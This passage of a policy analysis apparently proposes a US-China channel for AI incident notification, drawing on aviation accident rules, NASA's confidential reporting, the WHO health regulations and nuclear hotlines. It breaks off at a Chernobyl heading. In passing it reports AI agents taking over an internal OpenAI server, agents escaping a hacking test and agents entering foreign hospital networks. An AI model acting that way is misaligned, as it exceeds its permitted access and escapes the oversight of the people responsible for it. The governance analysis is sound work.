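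The public evidence does not support Bessent's claim that the hackers used a Chinese AI model, though he may have had secret intelligence. French investigators cited the hackers' infrastructure, a link to a propaganda outlet and traces of Persian. World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」* adds that the Paris prosecutor cited internet addresses traced to Iran. These clues concern who carried out the attack, not what software they used. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) described the claim as not yet independently substantiated. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Yin's *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese professor who also noted the lack of evidence.

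Bessent went further in a CNBC interview on 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen. He said that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That is wrong, because the GTG-1002 operators and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude, an American model. He was arguing that US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models, which might explain why he put it so strongly, according to the Reuters report of the interview in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

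In the same interview he described an agreement with Xi to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Public accusations had therefore not ended cooperation between the leaders, but they could still weaken a warning channel, particularly as Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official who received a notice from his office might reasonably wonder whether its contents would appear in a speech two days later. It would be better for a technical office that makes no public accusations to send the notices.

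A useful warning to Beijing would have named the type of controller under attack and, if Washington knew it, the AI model involved, and asked the model's developer to look for related accounts. Chinese shops and blood banks could have used the information about the controller even if Washington had named the wrong model. The developer might have found nothing, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without leaving records with the developer.

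The United States may have had a chance to warn others before the French attacks. Food had spoiled in shops on US military bases that summer after refrigerators heated up overnight. KJZZ reports that US officials suspected Iran but that the Pentagon had not confirmed a cyberattack. The US government may have warned its allies privately. If it did not, describing the failures without naming a culprit could have given French shops about two months to check their controllers.

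### Which misuse events suit a bilateral channel

A bilateral channel can handle misuse when the receiving government can act on the message without first accepting blame. That depends on who the sender suspects and what the sender asks for.

| Suspected author | What the bilateral channel can carry | What needs another route |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists without state backing | Warnings and requests to close accounts or keep records | Names and evidence for trial, through police and courts |
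| A third state using a model from the other country | Signs of the attack and a request to the developer | Blame, through diplomats; warnings to victims elsewhere |
| Someone attempting biological misuse | A request to stop the person and secure the laboratory | The health warning, through public-health authorities |
| The other government | A short warning if the damage may spread to both countries | Evidence, through victims and allies; protests, through diplomats |
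| Nobody identified yet | Effects and protective steps | Attribution, once investigators have evidence |

For GTG-1002, the urgent messages should have gone to the targets and their governments, with indicators they could search for. Governments already have a way to share these. The University of Melbourne article cites an advisory with detailed indicators that the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners published about Chinese state-sponsored espionage. But publishing indicators also tells the hackers what investigators know, so the targets should get them privately first.

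Neither the US nor the Chinese government will report its own spying while the operation is going to plan. But either might have a reason to if an agent it had sent to spy on one ministry began to spread through hospitals and ignored commands to stop. That government could send the other the signs of the intrusion and a way to block it, without saying who had launched the agent. The other government would probably guess who was responsible, but its hospitals could still use the information.

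## Aviation: accident notification and confidential reports

Aviation authorities have long had to notify other countries of a crash before anyone knows whether a fault, a mistake or an attack caused it. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, first adopted the annex in 1951. The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), has applied since 28 November 2024, and ICAO still presented it as current in 2026.

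### Who tells whom after a crash

Annex 13 defines an accident as an event that occurs between the moment someone boards an aircraft to fly and the moment everyone has got off. Someone must also die or be seriously injured, or the aircraft must go missing or suffer structural damage that would normally need major repair. A serious incident is an event that had a high probability of becoming an accident, such as a near-collision. ICAO notes that the two differ only in the result, and serious incidents go through the same notification procedure as accidents.

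The definition of an accident excludes injuries that one person inflicts on another, such as in a stabbing on board, but it has no such exception for damage to the aircraft. The threshold for damage is therefore cause-neutral, and an airliner's breakup in flight counts as an accident whether a worn part or a bomb caused it.

Suppose an airliner crashes in Brazil. It was designed and assembled in France, is registered in Ireland and is leased to a Kenyan airline. Brazil must notify France, Ireland and Kenya "with a minimum of delay", and ICAO too, because the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. If it had crashed in the open ocean, Ireland would have had to send the notices.

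If the country where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the state of registry or of the operator must notify that country and the states where the aircraft was designed and built. An equivalent rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, provided that OpenAI had told the US government.

ICAO lists thirteen items for the first message. They include the type of aircraft, the time and place, the number of dead and injured, any dangerous goods on board and a contact who can be reached at any hour. The list also includes a description of what happened, but not the cause. The sender must not delay the message because information is missing, and must send the missing information as soon as it can. This rule would not excuse OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case, which the company explained by saying it wanted to understand more of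 the facts first.

### The investigation and its deadlines

Brazil would lead the investigation unless it delegated the work to another state or a regional body. Ireland, Kenya and France could each appoint an accredited representative, normally a professional accident investigator. These representatives may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. They can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. They need Brazil's consent to reveal findings, but they can report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a danger.

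A country whose only connection to the crash is that its citizens died has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the site, follow the progress of the investigation and see the facts Brazil has approved for release.

| Step | Deadline in the current edition |
|---|---|
| First notification | As quickly as possible |
| Preliminary report to the other states and ICAO | 30 days after the accident, or at once if it concerns an immediate danger |
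| Other states' comments on the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 on request |
| Public final report | 12 months if possible; otherwise a public statement on each anniversary |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | 90 days |

For accidents that attract strong public attention, the current edition also recommends publishing a preliminary report within 30 days. Investigators must recommend urgent preventive measures to other countries at any stage, without waiting for any of these reports.

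Nobody can force a state to follow these rules. A government may depart from many of them if it tells ICAO. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, ICAO does not normally take part in investigations unless the responsible state asks. If the investigating state publishes nothing for too long, the other participants can ask it for permission to release the safety issues. They can release them if the state does not reply within 30 days, but not if it explicitly refuses.

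### Separating safety from blame

An Annex 13 investigation has the sole purpose of preventing accidents and must be separate from any proceedings that decide blame or liability. The investigating body must also be independent of the aviation regulator, whose decisions may have contributed to the accident.

People who fear prosecution tell investigators less, so ICAO restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' own analysis for purposes other than the investigation. A court can still obtain a record if it cannot establish an important fact without that record and the designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing it outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The authority may consider whether the record points to gross negligence or criminal intent.

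If investigators suspect what ICAO calls unlawful interference, such as hijacking or sabotage, the lead investigator must immediately ensure that the security authorities of the countries concerned are informed. Police can then open a criminal inquiry while the safety investigation continues with different staff. The two inquiries have to share some evidence. For example, a court official can carry a flight recorder to the laboratory so that it stays in legal custody while safety investigators read its data.

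A country therefore doesn't have to decide whether a plane crash was an accident or a crime before notifying others. If a crime is suspected, a criminal inquiry begins and the safety investigation continues. An AI channel could work similarly. If an agent broke into a foreign hospital, engineers could look for the flaw that let it in while police looked for anyone who had directed it.

In practice, some states have ended safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and some final reports have come late or never appeared. On 27 March 2026 ICAO announced changes to Annex 13 because recent accidents with suspected unlawful interference had raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently or finish. The changes will not apply until 23 November 2028.

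### NASA's confidential reports

Annex 13 covers accidents and incidents that a state decides to investigate, but many warnings come from smaller events that only the crew knows about. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

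The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by setting up a voluntary reporting programme. It asked NASA, the space agency, to run the programme because pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. Anyone who sees a danger can use it, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators.

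Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes any other details that could identify the people involved and eventually destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. NASA has no power to fix hazards itself, so if a report describes one, such as a confusing chart, it alerts whoever can fix it.

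The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, the reporter also has some protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
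- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

Confidentiality has similar exclusions. NASA warns people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes such as hijacking and drug running, because it forwards those reports to the responsible agencies with names attached.

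Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The volume shows that aviation workers trust the system, but it does not measure how many crashes the system has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may not mean that flying has become more dangerous.

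### The 737 MAX, October 2018 to March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. The crew on that flight regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail surface, but their entry in the aircraft's log omitted some of the most alarming symptoms. The next crew did not know how close the aircraft had come to crashing.

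Information moved quickly at first. Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines of the danger of a faulty sensor and reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted movement of the tail's stabilizer. Boeing then described MCAS to airlines by name. Indonesia published its preliminary report on 28 November, within the 30-day deadline.

Other countries did not get the FAA's estimate of the risk. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis found that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Those crashes would have been spread over decades, and the agency thought its instructions to pilots would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime. The analysis became public a year later, at a congressional hearing.

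On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, before investigators had established a cause. The United States followed on 13 March.

Annex 13 requires other states to give the investigating state relevant information when it asks, but Indonesia would have had to know the FAA's estimate existed to ask for it. Foreign regulators had also relied on the FAA's approval of the design and could not easily tell that the FAA was now less sure of it.

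In November 2018 a US airline captain complained through NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that the 737 MAX manual was badly inadequate. NASA could publish the complaint and pass it on, but it could not make Boeing or the FAA act.

For AI, this case suggests that a source state should have to share its estimate of whether a failure will recur, even when it believes the system is safe to keep running. A developer's government may want to protect a successful company and its own earlier decision to approve a product. China's grounding also shows why a receiving state should be free to act on a warning before anyone has proved the cause, even if the source state considers that an overreaction.

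Even a procedure with clear deadlines and rights depends on the cooperation of the state in charge. Ethiopia's final report came more than three and a half years after its crash. US investigators complained that Ethiopia had not properly included their comments, although Annex 13 requires the investigating state to include them in the report or attach them. The US investigators published the comments themselves.

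### Flight PS752, January 2020

Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces had fired missiles at US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and were expecting retaliation.

Iran led the investigation under Annex 13 because the crash happened on its territory. Its officials blamed a technical fault and denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. On 9 January Canada's prime minister said that intelligence from several sources pointed to an Iranian missile. Iran admitted responsibility on 11 January and called the shooting a mistake.

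The flight recorders did not reach a laboratory in Paris until July, although Annex 13 requires investigators to read them without delay. In its final report in March 2021, Iran blamed an air-defence operator who had mistaken the airliner for a threat after his unit misaligned its radar. Ukraine and Canada rejected the report as incomplete. Canada had lost 55 citizens, but under the annex those deaths alone entitled it to only the weaker rights of an expert.

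The whole world knew of the crash within hours, so the problem was Iran's false account of the cause rather than a lack of notification. Outsiders could contradict that account because Ukraine had sent investigators to the site, witnesses had filmed a missile, and foreign intelligence services had tracked the launch. Without that evidence, Iran might have kept to its first story for much longer.

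Three of the measures in ICAO's 2026 changes would suit such a case, although ICAO did not name the accidents it had in mind. A state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or third states to observe, and promptly give the public verified facts. All three are optional, and a government with something to hide is the least likely to use them.

If an AI agent run by one government damaged another country's hospitals, outsiders would probably have less evidence than they had about PS752. The hospitals would have records of the intrusion, but the records of who instructed the agent would be on the first government's computers. If that government said it had lost control of the agent, its claim would deserve little weight until someone independent had examined those records, but its warning that the agent was still spreading could be useful immediately.

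### How much of this AI can copy

Several researchers want to apply aviation's practices to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis proposes that the European Union separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. *Beyond Training* adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate from one another, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

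AI most obviously lacks independent investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. OpenAI had notified EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation. METR's six days at OpenAI were useful, but a company that can decide how long investigators stay and what they publish has more control over the investigation than an airline has after a crash.

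Others doubt that collecting reports will help much by itself. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack the specialist teams that investigate crashes. A patrol robot that bothers homeless people and a chatbot that gives bad dietary advice may have little in common except that both are called AI. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that collecting reports does not produce learning, and consider the analysis of AI incidents to be at an early stage. These are good reasons to start with a narrow class of events, such as agents entering outside systems without permission, where one developer's failure is likely to resemble another's.

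Aviation also has advantages that AI developers only partly share. Before an airliner carries passengers, a regulator certifies its design, and other countries usually rely on that approval. Every operator of the same type of aircraft can therefore learn what to check from a fault in one of them. A warning about one AI model can be just as widely useful, but no shared certificate records what the model is supposed to do, and its developer can change it overnight.

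Physical evidence also gives the country where a crash happens some power. It has the wreckage and usually the flight recorders, so the manufacturer must go there to examine them. After an AI incident, the affected state may have only network records, while the source state has the model, its instructions and its reasoning. An AI agreement that put the affected state in charge of the investigation would therefore also need to require the source state to preserve this evidence and, in serious cases, let an independent expert examine it.

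Airlines have strong commercial reasons to learn from each other, because a crash can frighten passengers away from the whole industry. AI companies have some of the same reasons, since a serious incident could bring regulation for all of them. But an explanation of a failure may reveal how a company trains its models, and a rival government may want that information for its own hackers. Protecting what states share would therefore matter more in an AI channel than in aviation.

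Confidential reporting for AI workers is worth trying, particularly for near misses like the one at OpenAI on 5 July 2026, when agents took over an internal server. An engineer who thought the tests should stop could have told an outside body without going to the press. The aviation rules would need changes, though:

- Removing names would not be enough. Thousands of pilots report every month, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report of a thousand agents escaping a hacking test would almost identify the company. The outside body would often have to publish general patterns instead of individual reports.
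- A waiver would have to cover different fears. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence. An AI engineer is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator cannot waive those unless the law lets it.
- The exclusion for crimes could swallow the system. Breaking into a computer is often a crime, so investigators might treat an agent's unplanned intrusion as one even when nobody intended it. The exclusion should depend on whether a person deliberately caused the intrusion.

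Aviation's rules for the first message are much easier for rival states to adopt than its rules for joint investigation, because a state can send a warning without opening its records to the other side. Joint investigation requires more trust, but it is possible. The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations in 2020, yet US investigators attended the reading of flight PS752's recorders in Paris. They had a right to take part because the aircraft was American-made, and the laboratory belonged to a third country. The United States and China could agree on a similar laboratory for AI records before either of them needs it.

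## Public health: deciding what to report before the cause is known

Health officials may have to judge whether a few unexplained illnesses could become an international emergency, whereas a plane crash is obvious to everyone involved. The International Health Regulations (2005) set out how they should decide and when they must warn the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. The regulations took effect in June 2007 and are legally binding on 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

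Earlier rules relied on a list of diseases. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) traces these rules to an 1851 conference of European states in Paris, which discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003, those three were still the only diseases that governments had to report. Under the old rules, states agreed to report outbreaks in exchange for other states restricting trade and travel only as far as science justified.

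### How a report reaches the WHO

Each state has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Clinics and local health departments report unusual illnesses upwards, and national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If they find that an event may be an international emergency, the focal point must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. It must then keep sending new information, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.

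These limits are looser than they look. The full text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes the 48-hour limit only in an annex on the abilities each state must develop. The article on notification sets only the 24-hour limit, which starts when the assessment ends, so a government can delay its deadline by prolonging its assessment. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit that would start when the focal point received the information, according to a compilation of proposals by WHO (2023). Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar, but the adopted article has no such limit. An AI agreement should include one, to prevent delays like OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

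States must also report some dangers they find outside their territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad. *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo* describes how this worked in Germany in 2016. On the night of 9 March, a German laboratory told the WHO, a hospital in Togo and the US disease control agency that a patient who had worked at that hospital had Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic disease. The next day Germany's public health institute formally notified the WHO and the focal points of Togo and the United States. On 12 March a surgeon who had treated the patient in Togo was flown to the United States, where he tested positive. The US authorities had known about the danger for more than two days when he arrived.

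The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, for example from journalists, doctors or other governments. It must first ask the state concerned to verify the report. The state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide the information it has. If the state turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO should tell other states what it knows when the danger is serious enough.

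Information that a state volunteers has more protection. The WHO generally may not pass it on to all other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local control measures are likely to fail. This gives a government some reason to consult the WHO early, but a neighbour may learn of an outbreak later than it would like.

### The Annex 2 test

Annex 2 of the regulations contains a flowchart that officials use to decide whether to notify. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. Officials must go through four questions for other diseases that have caused serious international outbreaks, such as cholera, Ebola and yellow fever, and for any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause is unknown. If the answer to any two is yes, the state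 must notify the WHO.

Mexico's outbreak of April 2009 shows how the test works. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, surveillance systems alerted the authorities on 18 March to an unusual number of flu-like illnesses. On 11 April Mexico began discussing the outbreak with the WHO's regional office for the Americas, and notified the office a few days later. The answers in the last column are reconstructed from what officials knew at that point.

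| Question | One thing that counts as a yes | Mexico, mid-April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases for that place and time | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, or an odd season | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar cases abroad | Unclear |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past | Probably, given what happened during SARS |

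The first two answers were enough, so Mexico did not need to know what was making people ill or whether it would spread. On 18 April the United States reported two children in California with a strain of H1N1 influenza. The United States based its notification on laboratory results, while Mexico based its own on a count of sick people. Nobody had yet established that both countries were reporting the same virus, which later caused a pandemic.

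Even with the test, Mexico took about four weeks after the first alert to send its notification, because officials first had to recognise that the local reports together showed something unusual.

In a later case, Cambodia reported an unknown illness that was killing children. According to Fearnley and Li (2013), it turned out to be hand, foot and mouth disease, which is usually mild. If Cambodia had waited for the diagnosis, it might have decided that such a familiar disease was not worth reporting.

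### Suspected attacks

The regulations define a disease as an illness that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". Suppose several postal workers in one city fall ill with anthrax in their lungs. The illness is serious and unusual, so the government must notify the WHO, regardless of whether the spores came from an infected animal hide or a letter sent to kill. A separate article requires the government to share all relevant public health information about such unexpected events, whatever their source.

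The WHO does not then look for the culprit. The regulations exclude law enforcement and security measures from their definition of a health measure. When an event falls within another international organisation's field, the WHO must inform that organisation. It must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, about an event involving radiation.

Negotiators considered referring to attacks more directly. *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, describes an interim draft that defined disease by its biological, chemical or radiological source. According to the commentary, this wording reflected the threat of weapons of mass destruction. The draft also dealt separately with suspected intentional releases.

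Some governments resisted because they feared the WHO would be drawn into security disputes and weapons inspections. WHO staff need countries to admit them as neutral health workers, and a government might keep them out if it thought they were gathering evidence against it. The final wording covers attacks without requiring anyone to allege that one occurred. When the United States accepted the regulations in 2006, it declared that it understood them to cover natural, accidental and deliberate releases. Iran objected to that declaration.

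A health ministry would also have struggled to apply a test of intent. It would have needed evidence from police or intelligence agencies, which could take months to gather, and finding intent would have meant accusing somebody, perhaps its own government. These are also reasons to use a cause-neutral threshold for AI incidents.

### Do countries reach the same answer?

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, published by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues in 2011, reports a test of the instrument. The researchers sent ten short, invented scenarios to 193 focal points, and 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the same scenarios, and the researchers used an answer as the standard if at least five experts agreed on it.

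The experts thought five of the ten events required notification. For a typical one of these, 82 per cent of focal points agreed, and at least 76 per cent agreed on each. The experts thought four other events did not require notification, but only about half of the focal points agreed. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

Focal points therefore recognised most serious events but would also have reported many minor ones. They agreed most readily on obvious cases, such as drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was serious, because Annex 2 sets no threshold for the number of cases. The question about international spread was particularly hard, accounting for five of the ten judgements on which they were most evenly split.

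Many officials also broke the rule that two positive answers require notification. Some 64 per cent of focal points did so at least once, and 15 per cent of all their assessments did not follow it. Following it strictly would have led them to report more events that the experts thought unnecessary to report, without catching significantly more of the serious ones. The officials seem to have used their own judgement to correct a test that is too easily met.

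Haustein and colleagues did not think over-reporting was a major concern while the number of notifications stayed low. The WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors, although the results were not especially favourable to the instrument. The study's main weakness is that its scenarios were invented, so officials did not face real pressures, such as a minister who wants to protect tourism. The study cites a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information, and suggests that the obstacles lay within countries.

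Later evidence supports that explanation. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* received replies from 121 of 196 countries in late 2019. Most focal points knew how to notify the WHO, but many had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) recommends more prescriptive criteria and better training. These changes might settle the argument about dengue, but they would not help a focal point that never hears about an outbreak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre had the same problem in the Medicare case.

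A similar study would be a cheap first step for AI. Governments could give their national contact points the same invented incidents and compare the answers, without revealing anything about real systems.

### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a public statement by health authorities in Wuhan, China, about pneumonia of unknown cause. It asked China to verify the report on 1 January and received information on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. It told all member states on 5 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

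The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, concluded that the declaration came too late. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that co-chair Helen Clark contrasted the formal procedures with computer systems that sift hundreds of thousands of data points a day for signs of disease. In its final report in May 2021, the panel blamed the regulations themselves, which it said "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The panel thought the WHO should have applied the precautionary principle to the early evidence.

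The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when the WHO's advisory committee first met. Declaring it then would have gained eight days. Those days might have mattered less than the panel's criticism suggests, because the panel also found that even after the declaration, many governments waited through February to act. The earlier delay in learning that the virus spread between people probably did more harm, since it affected how hospitals treated patients and how seriously other countries took the reports.

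China had behaved differently in 2013, when people began to catch a new bird flu called H7N9. According to Fearnley and Li, that outbreak led to more than 30 official notifications, several of them on the same day. New influenza subtypes are on the list of diseases that always require notification, so officials did not have to decide whether H7N9 was serious enough to report. That may explain part of the difference, although H7N9 did not spread easily between people, so reporting it was less alarming.

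The panel wanted the WHO to be able to send investigators to an outbreak without waiting for the country's permission. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* expressed doubt that countries would grant the WHO this power. So far they have not, and the WHO can still only offer to help.

### Punishing the country that reports

Reporting an influenza outbreak in 2009 hurt Mexico. Several countries, including Argentina and Cuba, suspended flights, and others banned Mexican pork, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork.

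Scientists in Botswana and South Africa used genetic sequencing to identify a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. The United States and the European Union announced restrictions on 26 November, the day the WHO named the variant Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants.

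Omicron was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. The Dutch public health institute later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before that report. Some of the southern African countries under the travel bans had reported no cases. The United States kept its ban until 31 December, when Omicron was already causing most new infections there.

Governments had a reasonable case for acting quickly, because they did not know how dangerous Omicron was and delaying its arrival even briefly could have helped hospitals prepare. But that argument supports brief restrictions on places where the variant is known to be spreading, and it weakened as soon as other countries found cases of their own.

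The regulations allow states to go further than the WHO advises if they have scientific grounds. A state whose measures seriously disrupt travel must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot make it lift the measures. No one knows whether the bans discouraged later reports, because a government that hides an outbreak to avoid a travel ban will not say so.

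Annex 2 treats the risk of restrictions as a reason to notify, because other countries need reliable information when trade could be affected. But that risk also gives the government filling in the form a reason not to report the event.

A state that reports an AI incident could face a similar penalty. If the United States disclosed that an American company's AI agents had broken into foreign hospitals, other governments might ban that company's products while still using a rival's model with the same weakness. An agreement could require a government that imposes such a ban to explain its evidence and review the ban as more facts come in. It should not prohibit early restrictions altogether, because some turn out to be right, as China's grounding of the 737 MAX did.

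### The 2025 changes and the United States

An amended version of the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO counts 182 of the 196 parties as bound by it. Several changes respond to the problems of early 2020:

- Annex 2 now specifically tells officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.
- A state that lacks the information to complete the test "should" consult the WHO, where the earlier text said "may".
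- The WHO "should" share what it knows about a serious danger if the state concerned refuses help. Previously it had a free choice.
- The WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, when a disease is spreading widely or is very likely to.

The United States rejected these changes in July 2025, so it is not bound by them. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought the changes could interfere with the country's right to set its own health policy. The WHO's director-general replied that the WHO cannot order lockdowns. The text supports him, since it defines the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Kennedy and Rubio made a stronger point when they complained that the amendments did too little about political influence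 and censorship during epidemics, particularly by China. The WHO still cannot investigate an outbreak inside a country that refuses to let it in.

On 22 January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO. *Trump administration completes US' split from the World Health Organization* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the US health department accused the WHO of praising China's response to COVID-19 despite evidence that China had under-reported cases. The United States still owed the WHO about $260 million. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told CNN that the country could not lawfully leave without paying, but that the WHO had no power to collect the debt.

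Leaving the WHO does not clearly end a country's duties under the regulations. The regulations have no article on what happens when a member leaves, and non-members can be parties to them. A country that rejects an amendment remains bound by the older version. The United States is therefore probably still bound by the version without the 2024 changes, although it has stopped taking part in WHO-sponsored committees and working groups.

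US officials plan to replace some of what they have lost by making disease surveillance agreements with individual countries. These agreements can be fast and specific, but an outbreak may begin in a country that has no agreement with the United States. The channel between the United States and China has the same limitation, so it would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case.

### What AI could borrow from the WHO

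Governments could write a test like Annex 2 for AI incidents, but the health deadlines would be too long. Two days to assess an event and another day to report it may be acceptable for many diseases, but one of the suspected ShinyHunters break-ins took about three hours.

Over-reporting would also be a bigger problem for AI incidents. Haustein and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because focal points sent few notifications. Half of the focal points that replied said they used Annex 2 less than once a month, and another 18 per cent had not used it at all in the past year. By contrast, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents by October 2026. If every government reported at that rate, officials might stop reading the notices carefully.

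The WHO's power to act on unofficial reports is the most valuable thing to copy. No international body has a comparable power for AI. The OECD and the AI Incident Database collect reports from the news, but neither can require a government to check whether a report is true and reply within a day. After the Hugging Face break-in, a body with that power could have asked the governments of all the leading AI developers to check with their companies.

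Without such a body, the United States and China could agree to answer each other's requests for verification. Each request would name a public report or list the addresses used in an attack, and the other government would have a fixed time to say whether it had found a connection. This would be weaker than the WHO's system, because no neutral body could warn other countries if one side refused to answer.

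Either government might also use requests to gather secrets. Asking whether a particular server took part in an attack should be routine, because the answer reveals little. But a government should be able to refuse a demand for a list of every agent a company is testing, which would reveal a great deal.

Outside evidence is also harder to get for AI incidents than for disease outbreaks. Any well-equipped laboratory with a sample can sequence a virus. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified Omicron this way, without help from the country where it first emerged, which is not known. After an AI incident, the developer or operator usually holds the decisive records, so verification would depend on whether the source state can get them from the company within the time allowed.

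An AI body would also need to protect its sources better than the WHO does. The WHO must normally show states the unofficial reports it receives, and can keep a source confidential only when it has good reason. The same rule would deter AI engineers from reporting incidents, because they are easier to identify than doctors when so few companies train the most capable models.

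## Nuclear accidents and military crises: notification treaties and hotlines

Nuclear agreements help countries warn their neighbours about radioactive material drifting towards them after a reactor accident, and reassure a rival during a military crisis that a strange event is not the start of an attack. An AI incident could require both the warning and the reassurance, because an AI agent out of control in a foreign hospital's network does damage and may also look like an enemy attack.

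### Chernobyl, April 1986

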